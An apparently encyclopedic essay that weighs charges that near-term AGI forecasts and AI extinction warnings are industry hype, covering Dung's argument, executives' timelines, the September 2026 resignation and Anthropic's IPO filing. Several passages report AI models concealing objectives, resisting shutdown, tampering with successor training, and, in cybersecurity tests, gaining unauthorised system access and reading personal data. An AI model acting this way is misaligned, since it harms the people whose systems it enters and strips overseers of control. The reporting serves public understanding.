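# Critiques of near-term AI forecasts as industry hype and ideology

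## The forecast of superhuman AI and the charge that it is hype

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. Definitions vary, and some critics say the term is too vague to use in forecasts. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, expect AI at or beyond human level within a few years. Some academics outside these companies argue that such AI could end human control of the future.

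Critics answer that these forecasts are hype, meaning promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. Many also explain the forecasts by who gains from them. They treat warnings this way as well as promises. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and so helps spread them. Whether such an explanation helps us predict the future of AI depends partly on what the forecast is and what reasons people give for it.

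### Dung's argument and its first premise

Forecasts in interviews seldom come with their reasons attached, so it helps to start from one that does. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, sets out a case in five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that could permanently disempower humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
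3. If someone does, at least some of this AI will be misaligned, which means that it does not try to do what its designers want.
4. If misaligned AI of this power exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed, and by 2100.

If all five premises are true, then before the end of the century people will permanently lose the ability to determine their own future. Because the argument is deductively valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises being true together. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader assigns a probability of 80% to the first premise, 80% to each of the next three if the earlier ones hold, and 100% to the last. The conclusion then has a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the reader lowers only the first premise, to 10%, the minimum falls to about 5%.

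Dung's argument gives only a lower bound on the risk, since other routes could lead to the same outcome. Dung mentions one, in which reckless or malicious people unleash a dangerous system on purpose. But that route needs equally powerful AI, so a reader who rejects the first premise has reason to reject both routes. This makes the first premise the natural target for a charge of hype. Arguments for AI risk generally include a similar "arrival premise", that people can build sufficiently powerful AI by a stated date.

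Dung counts AI as "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried, in the sense in which Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an amateur at chess. A small chance of success does not count, which makes the premise stronger than it looks. But Dung claims here only that such AI is feasible, and leaves the claim that someone will build it to the second premise. The AI also need not be superintelligent, meaning vastly better than humans at virtually everything. Dung thinks that AI which surpasses people only in some domains that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or scientific research, could be enough.

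The main support for the forecast is the record of scaling. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next token of a text (roughly, the next word). Their error at this task falls as a power law in the number of parameters in the model, the amount of training data, and the computing power, or compute, used in training. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in one of these quantities cuts the error by about the same proportion, as long as the model has enough of the other two.

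Predicting the next word well does not by itself give a model power over humanity, and Dung grants that these laws do not forecast other abilities, so the argument also relies on benchmark results. In the five years or so before Dung wrote, scores on nearly every test of interest had risen steeply with scale, and larger models had gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Dung adds that the distance from GPT-1 to GPT-4 seems greater than the distance from GPT-4 to human-level reasoning, so it would be quite a coincidence if progress stopped before reaching that level. Models could still stall at human level because they learn from text written at that level, but Dung answers that they also have advantages over people, including speed and a larger working memory.

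To assess whether enough compute will exist, Dung relies on a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who projected that computing will keep getting cheaper and that a growing economy will be able to spend more on training. Together, these trends imply that the compute available for the largest training runs will grow by a factor of about ten billion between 2025 and 2100. Finally, there is a lot of time left. When Dung wrote, more years remained until 2100 than had passed since AI research began in 1956.

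Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The compute projection matters only if scaling works. The point about time still holds if today's methods fail, since someone may find others, but it shows only that there is time for a breakthrough. Dung calls the case tentative and claims a "significant probability" for the premise, which is much milder than the paper's conclusion sounds on its own.

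The most important objection here, raised by some researchers, is that deep learning lacks an ingredient of intelligence that scale cannot supply, such as causal models of the world, a body, or the ability to learn from little data. Dung replies that present models already show versions of most of these, and that the burden of proof now lies with the objectors. The first reply has held up well. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, three years after they had struggled with elementary school arithmetic. He offers this as a reason to expect much more soon. The claim about the burden of proof is weaker, because a critic can equally say that the burden falls on whoever predicts an unprecedented machine.

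### "By 2100" and "within a few years"

Dung's title calls this argument "near-term". Company leaders use a different scale.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given a range of estimates for when AGI will arrive. Heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports one of the longest, five to ten years at the earliest. His 2026 estimates were shorter, and they shortened further over the year. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, reports that he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October that it was two to three. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he told a reporter in May that it could take four years or less.

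Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. In January he thought it might be one to two years away, though possibly much further, and saw a "very strong chance" that it would arrive in the next few years. By June he considered powerful AI likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

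Sam Altman of OpenAI has made less definite forecasts. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, quotes him from late 2025 as saying he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without models that do things humans cannot. Yet Altman had already declared in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started", and by July 2026 he claimed that the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human prediction, had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more definite, giving March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. An outsider could check whether OpenAI meets that target, although such a system would fall well short of AGI on most definitions.

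Anything that arrives by 2029 has also arrived by 2100, so for the same kind of AI, the short forecast can never be more probable than the long one, and it can easily be much less probable. If 2029 ends without AGI, Hassabis's October estimate will have failed, but Dung's premise will be about as plausible as before. Proof that deep learning can never produce AGI would weaken both claims, though some other method could still make Dung's premise true.

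The reasons differ as well. Seventy-odd years of further research and a ten-billionfold increase in compute do not support a date in 2028. Amodei's short timeline instead relies on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the building of the next AI, and he thinks that systems able to build their successors unaided may be one to two years off. There is some evidence of such a loop. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with such figures, because research has other bottlenecks. Dung says explicitly that the first premise does not depend on any loop of this kind, so showing that the loop is weak would undercut Amodei's timeline without affecting that premise.

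Defending "two to three years" with arguments that only support "this century" would be an equally bad mistake in the other direction.

### Three alleged motives

Critics who explain the forecasts by interest have three different interests in mind.

The simplest version of the charge is about money. Journalists at heise online, who call AGI "the fig leaf to justify burning billions of dollars", make this charge, and so do academic critics of the industry such as the linguist Emily Bender. A second group, mostly rival developers and investors who oppose new AI rules, alleges regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by burdening its competitors. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the motive is ideological. They trace the drive to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, for which they coined the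 acronym TESCREAL. One is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

The companies know about these accusations. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation draw accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

Each explanation fits some forecasters better than others. The commercial one fits a chief executive whose date falls within the period that investors care about. It does not fit Dung, who works at Ruhr-Universität Bochum and whose deadline lies far beyond any funding round. An ideological explanation might still apply to Dung, since the paper cites longtermist authors on the value of future lives. The regulatory explanation requires a forecaster who wants rules, as Amodei does. His June essay asks the US government to require testing and auditing of the most advanced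 models and to block the release of those that fail. That request alone does not show whether he wants the rules because they would hurt competitors.

### What a motive can show

A genealogical critique challenges a belief by pointing to how people came to hold it or whose interests it serves. Philosophers disagree about how much such critiques can achieve, but an everyday example illustrates the basic distinctions.

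Suppose the seller of a house pays a surveyor, who reports that the house is dry. The buyer learns of the payment and concludes that the house is damp. This is the genetic fallacy, concluding that a claim is false merely because of where it came from. The payment doesn't show that the house is damp, because sellers of dry houses pay surveyors too. She can reasonably set the report aside and return to whatever she would have believed without it, given the age of the house and the condition of neighbouring houses. The payment gives her an undercutting reason, which removes the support the report seemed to provide but leaves open whether the house is damp. If she then gets a high reading from her own damp meter, she has a rebutting reason, which suggests that the claim is false.

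However, the payment matters much less if the surveyor's report includes photographs and lists each reading with its location, because the buyer can then repeat the measurements.

Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, so part of the support for Dung's first premise comes from people who now sell AI. That would be a serious problem if we had only their word for the laws, but other laboratories can train models of different sizes and check whether the error falls as predicted. An executive's impression that progress will be fast over the next few months has to be taken largely on trust, because outsiders cannot reproduce it.

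The three questions below apply whenever someone attributes a forecast to its author's interests. They apply equally to critics, who may have books to sell or rival research programmes to defend.

1. Is the alleged motive real? It is not enough that the forecaster has some stake in AI; the forecast has to serve that stake. 澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis bases his shorter date partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Here the interest is easy to document, and it attaches to the very thing he offers as evidence.

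2. Does the motive explain the belief? People often have an interest in saying what they would have believed anyway. It helps to know whether the forecaster held the view before acquiring the stake, and whether people without the stake hold it too. Changes over time can also be informative. Hassabis had a commercial interest in AI throughout 2026, so that interest alone does not explain why his estimate fell from five years to two or three, unless the need for capital grew over the same months.

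3. Is there evidence that does not depend on the interested party? For the house this means the buyer's own meter. For AI it means first-order evidence, evidence about the systems themselves, which people with nothing to gain have collected or can check. Where such evidence is strong, it can settle whether the forecast is sound even if the motive turns out to be every bit as bad as the critic says.

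## The charge that extinction warnings are advertising

The idea that a warning can serve as an advertisement is older than the current argument about AI. In the essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's promise that its product will transform society, but says the result will be terrible.

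Two of Vinsel's examples are about social media. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that companies such as Google use the data they collect to predict and steer what people do. In the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, former employees of these companies describe how their products manipulate users. Vinsel thought that both accepted the companies' claims about how well the manipulation works. The companies had good reason to want people to believe those claims, because they sell advertisers influence over users. The journalist Joseph Bernstein made a similar point about the alarm over disinformation on Facebook, in a passage that appears in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. The alarm can help Facebook sell ads, because advertisers who hear that Facebook ads swung an election have reason to think the ads work.

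Vinsel connects this to what the historian David Brock calls "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually face. Someone who worries that genetically designed babies will make society less equal assumes that designing babies works. Meanwhile, the duller harms of technologies already in use get less attention.

Critics have their own reasons to exaggerate a technology's importance. Vinsel argues that since at least the 1990s, university researchers have won grants to study the ethics of one "emerging technology" after another, and that a researcher who expected the technology to amount to little would struggle to justify the funding. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he complains that academics who publicly decry the harms of technology often study newly hyped inventions that few people use and that have not yet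 hurt anyone.

Vinsel was writing about outsiders who believed press releases. Credulity might explain a documentary's claims, but it cannot explain what staff at an AI company believe about their own product, since they have seen the models and may own shares. A critic who accuses them of criti-hype needs another explanation.

Warnings about AI also differ from those about Facebook, whose critics feared the same persuasive power that its advertisers wanted to buy. AI customers want capable systems, but not ones that escape their owner's control. A warning about extinction therefore helps sell AI only if customers infer that anything so dangerous must also be useful.

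### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces his post on X, which drew 167 million views. In the post, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

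Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems do what their designers want) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. The State of AI quotes him as putting the risk of extinction within the decade above 10% and admitting that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*. Days later Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, in which he wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

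Both companies were preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) had reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially with the US securities regulator but had not settled on a date. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. Anthropic was closer to listing. Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word the risk that the product might end civilisation.

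Critics noticed that the most widely read extinction warning in years arrived while both companies were planning to go public. Marx (2026), who hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry, responded in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, an article for the news site Zeteo. Marx finds Coxon's scenario very like the plot of a science fiction film and urges readers not to trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading. The advice about trust is reasonable, but the comparison with films is a poor argument, because landing on the Moon was also a film plot before anyone did it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed.

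Zeteo had published the opposite view a day earlier. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Nate Soares (2026) argues that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. He adds that a weaker view, which puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more if companies rush to build superintelligence, has become mainstream among AI researchers. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence since long before ChatGPT. He has a stake of his own as co-author of the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he has no AI product to sell and wants the companies to stop.

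### Saying what one does not believe

The word "advertising" covers two accusations that need different evidence. One is that the speakers do not think AI is likely to kill anyone and give the warnings because they help the share price. The other is that the speakers believe the warnings, which also happen to be good for business.

The evidence of sincerity is fairly strong, at least for the people at the centre of the September episode. Coxon resigned, which is harder to explain away than his assurance that this was no stunt, since anyone running a stunt would say the same. It is difficult, though, to judge how much weight such a sacrifice should carry. Hubinger kept his job, but he admitted that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which would be an odd thing to invent for investors. Soares has not paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to *Ex–Google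 engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), and he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. None of this shows that they are right, since people have also given up their savings for prophecies that failed.

The belief in extinction risk is also older than OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that calling it a "corporate PR stunt" is "demonstrably false" because the concern goes back decades (transcript at openparliament.ca). In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including academics with nothing to sell, signed a statement about extinction risk. Both facts count against Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story. Krueger allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, which seems right, since an executive can believe in a danger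 and still overstate how soon it will come.

### Believing something convenient

Most careful critics don't allege lying. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour writes that he does not doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger. He points out that "tech people have been making such claims for years", and that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. In his account, the danger serves as the justification for the work, because if conscientious people do not build the technology with proper constraints, worse people will build it without those constraints.

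Once Seymour grants this, he can no longer dismiss the warnings as lies. He needs a reason to think that honest and well-informed people are mistaken, and the one he offers has nothing to do with money. The warnings rest on a theory, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that training may give an AI system a goal that nobody intended. The system would then have reasons to hide the goal, avoid being switched off and gather resources, because each of these helps with almost any goal. Seymour replies that a language model has no goals of its own and is a fixed function that turns inputs into outputs. Researchers may speak of its goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, much as one might say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. He thinks the theory wrongly treats such goals as real causes inside the system that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

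If this argument works, the warnings are mistaken, but whether it works does not depend on what Anthropic's staff stand to gain from their shares. It does not seem to work as it stands. A chess program is also a function with no inner life, yet it defends its king, sets traps and gives up pieces to win later, and an opponent who denies that it has goals is no more likely to beat it. The theory of misaligned AI requires systems that keep choosing actions that lead to some outcome, across many situations and despite obstacles. Whether those systems are conscious makes no difference. Seymour accepts that attributing goals to AI systems predicts their behavior well "in a range of tested circumstances", so he needs to explain why it would stop doing so for more capable systems.

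In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, responds to Coxon's remark about marketing. He says that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and concedes that the risks can be real. He still considers the warnings part of the industry's sales pitch, "intentional or not".

A critic who calls extinction warnings advertising is no longer arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose that every warning from Anthropic raises its share price by a dollar. The price would rise whether or not the danger was real, so the rise is not evidence either way. Serazio's point may still help explain why the press and the market give these warnings so much attention, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely.

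The companies can also look worse if the warnings are sincere. Newport takes the September statements at face value and concludes that employees of an American company are publicly describing a weapon of mass destruction that they are building, may be unable to control and do not intend to stop building. This is a more serious accusation than hype, and it is close to Coxon's own view.

A critic can accept that the warnings are sincere and still keep some of the charge's force by arguing from selection. Honest people differ widely about how powerful AI will become. Those who expect it to be enormously powerful are more likely to join an AI company, and investors looking for huge returns are more likely to fund founders who expect the same. A poll of the company's staff could then give too high an estimate even if everyone answered truthfully. Marks's remark about seniority fits this explanation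 as well as his own. Senior staff know more about the models, but they also tend to have joined earlier and to own more shares.

Selection also works in the other direction, because people who think AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to build it. Coxon, for example, left. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the number of worried employees is weak evidence either way about the size of the risk.

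### Do warnings bring in money?

Even the milder charge includes a factual claim, that warnings of extinction help to sell AI or AI shares. Critics usually support this claim with a plausible story. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing is more powerful than a technology that could end the species.

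In most industries, warning that a product is dangerous would be a strange way to sell it. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report which warns that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport means to show how absurd the AI companies' statements are, but the example also raises a difficulty for the advertising theory. A risk of fire doesn't make a truck more appealing, so the theory works only if buyers take an extinction warning as a sign that the product is powerful.

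OpenAI's founding is probably the clearest case of fear bringing in money. Seymour cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Elon Musk, an early backer, argues that AI could make humanity extinct while climate change would not. The danger was part of the reason to donate. But OpenAI started as a non-profit, and funding a project to prevent a disaster is different from buying a product because its dangers make it seem impressive.

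Critics of today's AI companies mostly point to timing. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without human help. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* sets this prediction beside the record sums the companies were raising. The prediction and the fundraising did coincide, but they would also have coincided if investors had ignored Clark and looked at the companies' accounts.

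Anthropic's IPO is a better test because it came about ten weeks after the Coxon and Hubinger statements. On 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, above a planned range of $70 to $78. This implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, even though US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

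Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had just warned publicly that the company's product might well kill everyone, and investors bought more than expected. That rules out the idea that such warnings scare away large amounts of capital, but it does not show that they attract it, because investors had ordinary reasons to buy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Growth like that could explain the higher valuation without the warning. Mowshowitz himself was not impressed by the growth. He notes that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by only about 4% on the news, and explains that people already knew its models had been doing poorly against those of its rivals for a time.

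According to a caption in Jacobin, the extinction talk "hasn't hurt business". The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the warnings help business. To show that, critics could point to investors paying more for companies that issue warnings than for similar companies that don't, or to a jump in demand after a warning that a product release or financial results couldn't explain, but they offer neither.

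Most of the evidence about the public counts against the charge. Serazio himself, citing a Pew survey from June 2026, calls AI a "deeply unpopular" technology. That is hard to reconcile with a successful campaign aimed at consumers, although AI could have become unpopular for other reasons, and people do buy things they resent. He has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In their commercials, the companies offer to organise a book club or help a child write a fan letter. If warnings of extinction helped sell subscriptions, one would expect the commercials to at least hint at the danger.

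If extinction warnings are advertising, they also have a political drawback, because they have moved lawmakers to propose banning the product. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime. Phillips was answering fellow left-wing writers who dismiss the alarm as criti-hype. The bill has been announced but is a long way from passing.

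Warnings might instead advertise a company as careful. The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little downside, and that doing so set it apart from its rivals as the safety-conscious company. This seems more plausible than Serazio's mechanism, since a bank choosing an AI supplier may well prefer one that takes risks seriously. But it explains warnings only from companies that present themselves as careful, and investors may not share the bank's preference. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

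### What Anthropic told investors

Before an IPO, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Those who sign it can be liable for material misstatements and omissions, so a false statement there carries more legal risk than one made on a podcast. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. OpenAI appears not to have published one by early December, so only Anthropic's warnings can be compared with a prospectus.

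Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, it went on to describe several ways in which it could lose control:

- Autonomous systems could, through misalignment or a tendency to preserve themselves, take harmful actions at scale without human intervention.
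- Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could therefore undermine that work or tamper with the training of its successors.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
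- The damage from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, change settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had given them. That finding is a problem for Seymour's argument, because the models did harm their makers did not want without needing goals of their own.

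The filing is only limited evidence of whether the company's warnings are sincere. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, but hardly anyone sues because a disaster failed to occur, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, and a cautious lawyer might have included extinction even if nobody at the company believed in it.

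How much Anthropic emphasizes extinction risk is more informative. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk seriously, finds that Anthropic mentions it only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an everyday engineering matter and tries to sound like a normal company. He thinks it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. In the video for investors, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles", although he added that the company must manage the risks carefully.

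Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was an occasion to use fear of extinction if that fear helped sell shares, but the company apparently judged that investors would rather hear about extraordinary benefits and revenue. On the cover, it describes its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which fits the idea that it markets itself as careful much better than the idea that it uses fear of extinction as advertising.

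The passages on catastrophe that Nolan and Mills quote give no dates, though Amodei had written in January that powerful AI might be one to two years away. Anthropic's case to investors does imply a short timeline. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without this. A shareholder has to believe that something like this can happen reasonably soon. The commercial interest is therefore much easier to see in the forecast of rapid progress than in the forecast of extinction, and critics who conflate the two direct their charge at the one it fits less well.

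### An objection from the left

Many who call the warnings advertising also call them a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The warnings could be a distraction even if they were accurate. That would be a better reason to spend more effort on present harms than to disbelieve in future ones.

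Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer share the concern with present harms but think "hype" is the wrong word for the problem. *Why We Fear AI* (2025) treats fears of AI as, in large part, fears about capitalism and about who controls the technology. They object that calling AI hype suggests that it does not work and that the trouble will pass once investors notice. But a system can be worth buying for an employer even if it does the job worse than a person. For example, a translation agency can use a machine that translates badly to cut a translator's pay, by sending her its output to correct at half her old rate.

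On this view the critics repeat a mistake that Vinsel warned about. They take their subject from the companies' claims and argue over whether AI is as powerful as its makers say, when its effect on wages may depend more on employers' bargaining power. Blix and Glimmer's argument does not require AGI, so it does not support the forecasts of Hassabis or Amodei. But it does count against the common inference that the technology is not a serious threat because the extinction talk is marketing, since the translator has lost half her income whether or not the marketing was honest.

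## Bender, Gebru and the 2023 letter calling for a pause

The complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from people like the translator is older than the warnings of September 2026. Its best-known version dates from March 2023, when a campaign group cited four researchers' work to support a warning that the researchers considered hype.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the laboratories to spend the pause developing safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the AI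 researcher Yoshua Bengio. The count eventually passed 31,000, but the pause did not happen.

The letter opens by claiming that extensive research shows AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. A note lists this research alphabetically, so *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) comes directly before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes about machines far more intelligent than people, whereas the dangers described in *Stochastic Parrots* do not require an intelligent machine. *Stochastic Parrots* asks whether language models are getting too big. It argues that training large models harms the environment, and that this harm falls hardest on the communities least likely to benefit. It also argues that datasets taken from the internet overrepresent dominant viewpoints, and that as they grow it becomes harder to know what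 is in them.

The letter gives no date for AGI. To support its claim that AI systems were already becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", it cites two reports on GPT-4, one from OpenAI and the other from researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Both companies stood to gain from favorable assessments of GPT-4. Critics could have objected to this conflict of interest, but Bender and Gebru's objections were broader.

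### The reply

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) answered the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agree with part of the letter, and had already proposed some of its recommendations in 2021, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they think that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadows these recommendations and steers the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds", a phrase from the letter.

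They attribute the interest in such minds to longtermism, which they call a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems do now. They describe the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, broadly committed to a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. They write that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread misinformation and prejudice, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands.

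Gebru and her co-authors also argue that people who read about AI systems described as minds are more likely to trust the output uncritically, and may blame the system for damage that is the responsibility of the company that built it. They want the law to hold builders accountable for what their products produce and to make them disclose their training data and model architectures.

Bender and Gebru also reject the letter's suggestion that society must adapt to whatever AI brings. They argue that the race to build larger models is a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive", which regulation can change. They want a say for people AI systems already affect, such as workers traumatised by filtering model outputs and artists whose work companies have taken. They do not want to leave the matter to technology executives or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money.

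Much of this is compatible with the letter. The institute also asked for liability, audits and new regulators, and calling for a moratorium implies that the development is not inevitable. The claim that the letter addresses none of the present harms is too strong, because its signatories ask whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and propose the watermarks that the critics had just praised. The critics are right that the letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

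The reply combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The technical claim is that language models produce plausible text without understanding it. The claim about motive is that profit drives the companies and longtermism drives the people who warn about extinction. The claim about effect is that these warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

Only the claim about the technology could be evidence against an early date for AGI. If language models lack something that human-level performance requires, and nobody is about to supply it, then a forecast of two to three years is probably wrong, whoever makes it. The claim about motive can at most give a reason to trust the forecast less, and the claim about effect is irrelevant to the date.

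The claim about motive also does not explain well why so many people signed. Longtermism may explain why the institute wrote the letter, but Gebru and colleagues were "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed it, and they do not suggest that all of these people want to colonise space. They do say that academics in the field are largely beholden to Silicon Valley, but that would be a reason for academics not to sign a letter calling on Silicon Valley to pause.

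### *The AI Con* and after

Bender developed the position with the sociologist Alex Hanna in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In a passage on the website of the podcast Voices of VR, they call AI "a marketing term" that people use when they profit from making a technology seem similar to humans. The book divides believers in powerful AI into "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems, and "doomers", who expect it to end humanity. Bender and Hanna treat these as two versions of the same view, since both groups take for granted that immensely powerful AI is coming.

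The critics are right that both groups share the premise that superhuman AI is coming. Altman and Soares disagree about almost everything else, but both believe people can build it. This doesn't make the premise false. Agreement between opponents usually supports a claim, and it counts for little only if both sides got the belief from the same source. Gebru and Torres argue that something like this happened with AGI. Without their history, comparing the groups to two sides of a coin shows very little.

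None of the three had softened their criticism by 2026. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a May episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised a panel on existential risk that Bernie Sanders had hosted, calling it a stage in the senator's "descent into doomerism". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender warned that the influx of capital could be used to steer regulators towards hypothetical dangers, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). She wants regulators to look at harms to workers, the environment, education and healthcare.

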